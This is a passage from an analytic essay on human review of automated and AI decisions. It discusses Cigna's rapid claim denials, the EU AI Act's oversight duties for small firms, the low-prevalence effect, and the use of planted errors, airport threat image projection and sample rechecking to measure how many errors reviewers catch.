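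The company's statement about individual review is the one relevant to oversight, and it conflicts with the internal records and the former doctors' accounts. The 94 percent figure describes claims the software approved, so it doesn't show how carefully doctors reviewed the rest. It also doesn't matter that the software only matched codes, since a doctor can sign off on a simple program's output as thoughtlessly as on an AI system's.

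At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or the full working time of more than 70 doctors for two months. If the records are right, Cigna's doctors had too much work to review claims carefully, so nobody needed to tell them to be careless. These overseers had medical degrees, and a course on automation bias would not have helped them because they had no time to open a file.

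### Overseers with nobody above them

Many of the organisations that the AI Act covers are too small to give their overseers much help or put much pressure on them. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 17 percent of EU firms with 10 to 49 employees used AI in 2025, compared with 30 percent of firms with 50 to 249 employees and 55 percent of larger ones. But the EU has roughly 1.3 million firms with 10 to 49 employees, 200,000 with 50 to 249 and 43,000 larger ones. Together, these figures suggest that about seven in ten of these AI-using firms have fewer than 50 employees.

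Eurostat's survey leaves out the roughly 23 million firms with fewer than ten employees, many of which are one person working alone. If only 5 percent of them used AI in their work, that would be more than a million deployers, over three times as many as among all larger firms. In most of these small firms, the owner probably oversees the software herself.

She can still limit her workload and read a contract before she looks at the software's summary of it. She can't easily arrange a second reviewer, and nobody will coach her or question her approvals. An outside organisation could provide some of this support. In Bell's study, the camera company's staff, rather than the employer's, watched and scored the videos, and a professional association could in principle do the same for its members' files. The software's supplier could offer the service more cheaply, but has less reason to emphasise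 the errors it finds.

### When the employer gains from good oversight

An employer's powers help oversight when the employer loses money or reputation from errors its overseers miss. A haulage company pays for its drivers' crashes, so it has a reason to let a supervisor spend part of the week reviewing video and coaching drivers. A hospital that misses a tumour may be sued. In such cases, the employer's interests are close enough to those of the people it serves that managers may slow the work down even if no law requires it.

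They are further apart when the errors fall on people outside the organisation who seldom find out. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal against these refusals, so a wrong refusal usually saved it money. A rejected job applicant rarely learns that the software misread her qualifications, and the firm hires somebody else. Managers in such places see the effects of slow reviewing every week but almost never see those of a missed error. They have the same powers to select, supervise and coach as the haulage company, but more reason to use them to raise output.

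Article 26 could have the opposite effect if authorities read "necessary support" to include enough time per case. Otherwise, a firm could train all its reviewers, keep the quota that stops them from applying the training, and still have a good case that it had complied.

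## Testing overseers with planted errors

If managers never see the errors that reviewers miss, their employer can plant errors deliberately. A bank could slip 50 loan files with wrong scores in among the real ones and count how many its reviewers reject. Airports have long done something similar by adding images of guns and bombs to baggage scans. This shows how well staff spot threats and also counters the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

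### Why people miss rare errors

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among pictures of other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues later found the same effect with X-ray images of luggage, where people missed 20 percent of targets when half the bags held one and 46 percent when 2 percent did. WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, reported an example from one of his talks. If 20 bags containing weapons are in a stack of 40, a typical person misses about four of them, but if the same 20 are in a pile of 1,000, that person misses eight or nine.

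Part of the explanation is what people come to expect. Suppose that a dark shape on an X-ray is 20 times as likely to appear in a bag with a weapon as in a bag without one. If a share p of all bags hold weapons, the chance that this bag does is

20p ÷ (20p + 1 − p)

The chance that the bag holds a weapon is 95 percent when half of all bags do, and 29 percent when 2 percent do. A screener who stops a bag only when she thinks it more likely than not to hold a weapon will stop this one in the first case and let it through in the second. Her reasoning about the odds is sound, but she should stop the bag both times because a missed bomb does far more harm than a needless search.

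People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes both a stricter standard for saying "yes" and a shorter search before saying "no". Eye-movement studies described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 members of the public and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. These explanations are compatible, since someone who expects to find nothing has less reason to concentrate on the search.

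Even with this effect, a more accurate AI system can leave fewer errors uncorrected. If reviewers missed errors at the rates in the 2005 experiment, a system that was wrong half the time would leave 35 uncorrected errors in every 1,000 outputs (500 × 0.07), and one that was wrong 1 percent of the time would leave three (10 × 0.30). But reviewers would catch a smaller share of the better system's errors than their record with the worse one suggests.

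Training does not remove the prevalence effect. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested officers who had recently been trained. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers examined five sets of bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth, where the officers found a larger share of them. They continued to do better in the fifth set, although weapons were rare again. The officers already knew how to recognise the weapons when they started, so lack of knowledge can't explain the early misses.

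Telling overseers about the effect probably won't help much either. Wolfe told Scientific American, in *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over it. Forcing people to wait before answering did not work, nor did showing them which parts of the image they had yet to look at. Recording them on video improved detection overall but did not close the gap between rare and common targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists remedies that Wolfe's group tried, only one of which raised detection of rare targets. It gave people bursts of cases with common targets and immediate feedback, but it also caused more false alarms.

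### What planted targets change

Planted errors make errors less rare, tell an overseer straight away what she missed, and give her employer a catch rate. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the first two effects in four experiments with students who searched for letters on a screen. In one experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O, each of which appeared in a tenth of the real displays. The researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a target, usually the same one of the two letters. Detection of that letter in the real displays rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. Detection of the other letter rose by three points, which could be chance.

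In an earlier experiment, some students saw only one of the two letters in the planted displays, and they got no better at detecting the other. An office that plants only misread payslips should therefore expect its reviewers to get better only at spotting those. Data from a game in which players search for illegal items support this. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Rarity seems to matter for each type of target separately, so reviewers who often catch one kind of error may still overlook a rarer one.

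The planted displays helped with the common letter even when students never learned how they had done. Students who got feedback scored about seven points higher, but this gap was not clearly smaller in the blocks without planted displays. The seven-point gap may partly reflect which students ended up in which group. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because a student who misses a planted target and is never told will go on thinking that targets are rare.

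A test closer to case review gave a less favourable result. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, wanted to replace the second radiologist who reads each mammogram in Australia. Volunteers searched simple images, 4 percent of which contained a target standing in for a tumour. In one arrangement, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image, and the time saved went to planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target to 44 percent. The single readers probably found more real targets, but they also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they were better at telling images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial. Each experiment had about 14 first readers, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but planted cases clearly aren't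 an easy substitute for a second reader.

These experiments used many planted targets. An office that reviews 10,000 outputs a month, 1 percent of them wrong, would have to plant 1,000 errors a month to raise the share of errors to 10 percent. Planting 50 would raise it to about 1.5 percent. Fifty planted errors are enough to measure a catch rate, but they will barely change what reviewers expect to find.

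### How airports combine selection, training and testing

In airport X-ray screening, employers use almost all the powers they have over overseers. The psychologist Adrian Schwaninger and his colleagues in Switzerland developed separate tests of screeners' visual ability and knowledge. The first, which is useful for choosing recruits, measures whether a person can pick out a gun or knife that is turned at an odd angle, half covered or surrounded by clutter. The second measures whether a screener knows which items are banned and what they look like on an X-ray.

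Screeners can learn the second skill. A bomb looks very different on an X-ray than on a table. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies, including work by Schwaninger's group, which show that screeners need computer-based training at the start and regularly afterwards to reach and keep a high detection rate. International rules require both initial and regular training. This is some of the best evidence for training in the research on oversight, and it concerns practice on the kind of images screeners will have to judge.

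In an eye-tracking study, people who practised searching X-rays of cluttered bags got better at recognising weapons they had looked at, but no better at looking in the right place. They also did worse when the weapons were unfamiliar. In Becker's eye-tracking experiment, planted targets made students less likely to miss a letter because they had never looked at it (12.5 percent of targets, down from 17.8), but did not clearly improve their recognition of letters they had looked at. If the same holds for loan files, a course on typical errors would help overseers recognise the errors they look at, and planted errors would help them look at more of the errors, so an employer needs both.

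Many airports test screeners on the job with threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener decides whether to stop it. She then learns that the weapon was not real, and the machine records whether she found it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average detection rate of 88 percent at one European airport. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they return to the machine. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. The two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and much of the American data is secret.

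The 88 percent probably overstates the screeners' skill. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the projected images, and the screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to float or cut through a shoe, and in others it was in an implausible place, such as on top of a small purse. They judged 65 percent of the images unrealistic for loose items in a tray, compared with 8 percent for weapons projected into bags. A screener who learns to spot these flaws will score well without getting better at finding real weapons. The scores are still useful for comparing people, because screeners who do well on projected images also tend to do well in their certification test.

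### What the American covert tests found

Covert tests cover the whole checkpoint. Undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security try to carry mock weapons and explosives through screening run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). In 2015 they succeeded more than 95 percent of the time, and the acting head of the TSA lost his post. The department's inspector general told Congress that the results were the same at every airport and that technology, procedures and people had all failed (DHS OIG (2015)).

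The department ordered the TSA to retrain its screeners that June. The agency also replaced recruits' training at individual airports, often taught by screeners with other duties, with a central course. The inspector general's staff tested checkpoints again in 2017. IFSEC Global reported that they still got through more than 70 percent of the time, while TravelPulse's *TSA Fails 80 Percent of Homeland Security Tests* put the figure at 80 percent. The unclassified summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), again reported weaknesses in both screeners and equipment.

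On those figures, checkpoints stopped fewer than one tester in 20 before the retraining and between one in five and one in three after it. New scanners probably contributed little to this large improvement, because software and installation problems had delayed them. But the TSA had also changed its leadership, there was no untrained group of airports for comparison, and the number and difficulty of the tests are not public. Retraining may have helped, but it did not make the checkpoints reliable.

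The TSA was also poorly equipped to find out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked it to collect complete data on its X-ray operators' assessment results and to track whether airports acted on covert test results (GAO 2016). A later GAO report, *Basic Training Program for Transportation Security Officers Would Benefit from Performance Goals*, reached the conclusion in its title about the new central course. In 2020, GAO found that the agency monitored whether staff had completed their training but did not look for trends from one year to the next, though it had more reason than most agencies to look beyond attendance records.

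The gap between 88 percent for projected images and 30 percent or less for covert tests has several causes. One figure is European and the other American, and an undercover tester may carry the weapon on her body, where no X-ray of luggage would show it. The gap is still a useful warning that a planted error tests one person at one screen. If a loan reviewer rejects a wrong score but the bank's software sends the refusal letter anyway, her catch rate will look excellent even though the applicant was refused. An employer should occasionally follow a planted case through to the end.

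### Rechecking a sample

An employer can also measure oversight without planting errors, by having someone repeat part of the work. The US rules that limit how many cervical smears a laboratory worker may read in a day also require this. A supervisor or another qualified person must re-examine at least 10 percent of the smears judged negative, chosen at random but including some from women at higher risk, before the laboratory reports those results. When a woman is found to have cancer or a serious abnormality, the laboratory must also re-examine any negative smears of hers that it still has from the previous five years. A benefits office could copy this by reopening similar files whenever an appeal succeeds.

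Unlike planting, rechecking finds errors that really occurred, including kinds nobody would have thought to plant, and corrects them. But the rechecker is looking for something even rarer than the first reader was, because the first reader has already removed some of the errors. She is also subject to the prevalence effect, so she may miss errors and the laboratory may overestimate its readers. Planting a few known errors in the rechecking pile would show how reliable she is.

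### Ten thousand outputs a month

Suppose an office reviews 10,000 AI outputs a month and 1 percent of them, or 100, are wrong. It plants 50 errors and its reviewers catch 20 of them, a measured catch rate of 40 percent. With only 50 planted errors, chance can affect this rate, and a standard calculation (Wilson's method) gives a 95 percent interval of about 28 to 54 percent. That interval is wide, but it still rules out the 90 percent that a manager might have assumed.

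If reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones, 60 wrong outputs get past them each month, or 720 a year. The interval puts the monthly number between 46 and 72. Human review has cut the error rate from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, which is useful but much less protection than the office may have described to its customers. Reviewers would need to catch 90 percent of errors to bring the number down to ten a month.

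Here is what the office would have to do to learn the same thing from natural errors:

| Method | Extra files to review | What it yields | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 50 errors | 50 | 20 caught, 30 missed | 28% to 54% |
| Recheck 1,000 approved outputs | 1,000 | about 6 missed errors | 23% to 65% |
| Recheck 5,000 of all outputs | 5,000 | about 50 errors, 20 of them caught | 28% to 54% |

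The method in the middle row works because the office has to estimate only the errors its reviewers missed. It knows which ones they caught once somebody has confirmed that their overrides were right. Even so, this method gives a less precise estimate than planted files and takes 20 times as much reviewing. At three minutes a file, the method in the last row would take 250 hours a month, compared with two and a half hours for the planted files plus the time to prepare them.

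Fifty planted errors a month are too few to judge individual reviewers. If ten reviewers share them, each gets five, and one who catches two could have a true catch rate between about 12 and 77 percent. A manager who disciplines people on one month's results is therefore mostly punishing bad luck. After a year, each reviewer will have had 60, and for one who catches 40 percent of them, the range narrows to between 29 and 53 percent.

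Planted errors can also test a training course. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40 to 60 percent, the office would need to give about 100 planted errors to trained reviewers and 100 to untrained ones, which is four months' supply. No regulator now asks employers to know this much about the value of their AI literacy training.

### Where planting errors goes wrong

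A planted loan file doesn't require merging two images, as a planted test at an airport does, but reviewers can recognize it if it has no earlier correspondence or if planted files always arrive on a Monday. Colleagues will also tell each other what to look for. The best material is the system's own past mistakes, taken from appeals and complaints, with the names and dates changed. These are still mistakes that somebody noticed, so the catch rate will tend to be too high. An office can test for this by rechecking a sample of ordinary files every few months. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the planted errors and the rechecks suggest they catch only 40 percent of real ones, they have learned to recognize the planted files.

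Planting an error requires knowing the right answer, which nobody does when software predicts who will be good at a job. But parts of some of these systems can still be checked for errors. The technical fault in the child-protection tool had the same effect as planting errors, though it was accidental. An employer could similarly test whether a recruiter notices that the software has left out a candidate's degree, but this would not show whether she can tell when a correctly calculated prediction is unfair.

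Nobody should repeat that accident on purpose with real families, because a false low score could leave a child in danger. Airports avoid the problem because the planted weapon is only an image on the screen, and the machine immediately identifies it as a test. An office can use invented applicants and block any resulting letter or payment. Altering a real person's file is riskier, because that person is wrongly refused if the block fails. For continuous monitoring, the employer needs a simulation or a recorded feed. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes experiments with simulated security cameras in which people missed about 45 percent of threats when only two occurred in two hours. Simulated threats could be added to a guard's screens fairly safely. A carmaker can't plant hazards for its customers, although drivers also notice fewer hazards when hazards are rare.

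Planted errors also make people more suspicious, as in the breast screening experiment. If the catch rate rose from 40 to 60 percent, reviewers would stop 20 more errors a month. But if they also wrongly rejected one more in every hundred of the office's 9,900 correct outputs, that would be 99 more false alarms. This may be worthwhile in cancer screening, where a second test can clear most of the false alarms, but it probably isn't for routine invoices. The planted files should therefore include correct ones, so that the employer measures both the errors caught and the correct outputs rejected.

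Staff should know that the tests exist. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the planted targets because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists, and the volunteers still became more willing to report a target. Airport screeners also know about projected images, but not which bag will show the next one. In Germany, an employer generally needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' performance. Even where the law is looser, reviewers who see the tests as traps will put their effort into spotting the tests. The European airport rule seems a reasonable model, because a poor score leads to practice and another test before any harsher consequence.

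### Planted errors and AI

Planted errors have been tried with people who work with AI, but so far only in experiments. The two Pakistani trials that put deliberate mistakes into ChatGPT's suggestions used written cases, not patients, and did not continue into the doctors' daily work. Velasco and colleagues propose a yearly competence assessment, which could include planted errors. No published trial seems to have tested the routine use of planted errors with people who oversee AI for a living.

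The office with 10,000 outputs a month could run such a trial by giving a randomly chosen half of its reviewers planted errors with immediate feedback and the other half none. It would have to compare the halves on natural errors, because the first half would have had practice at finding planted ones. Each half would meet about 50 natural errors a month, so an improvement from catching 40 percent of them to catching 60 percent would take roughly two months to show. Somebody would have to recheck all 20,000 outputs, which would take about 1,000 hours, too much for a small lender but feasible for a national benefits agency.
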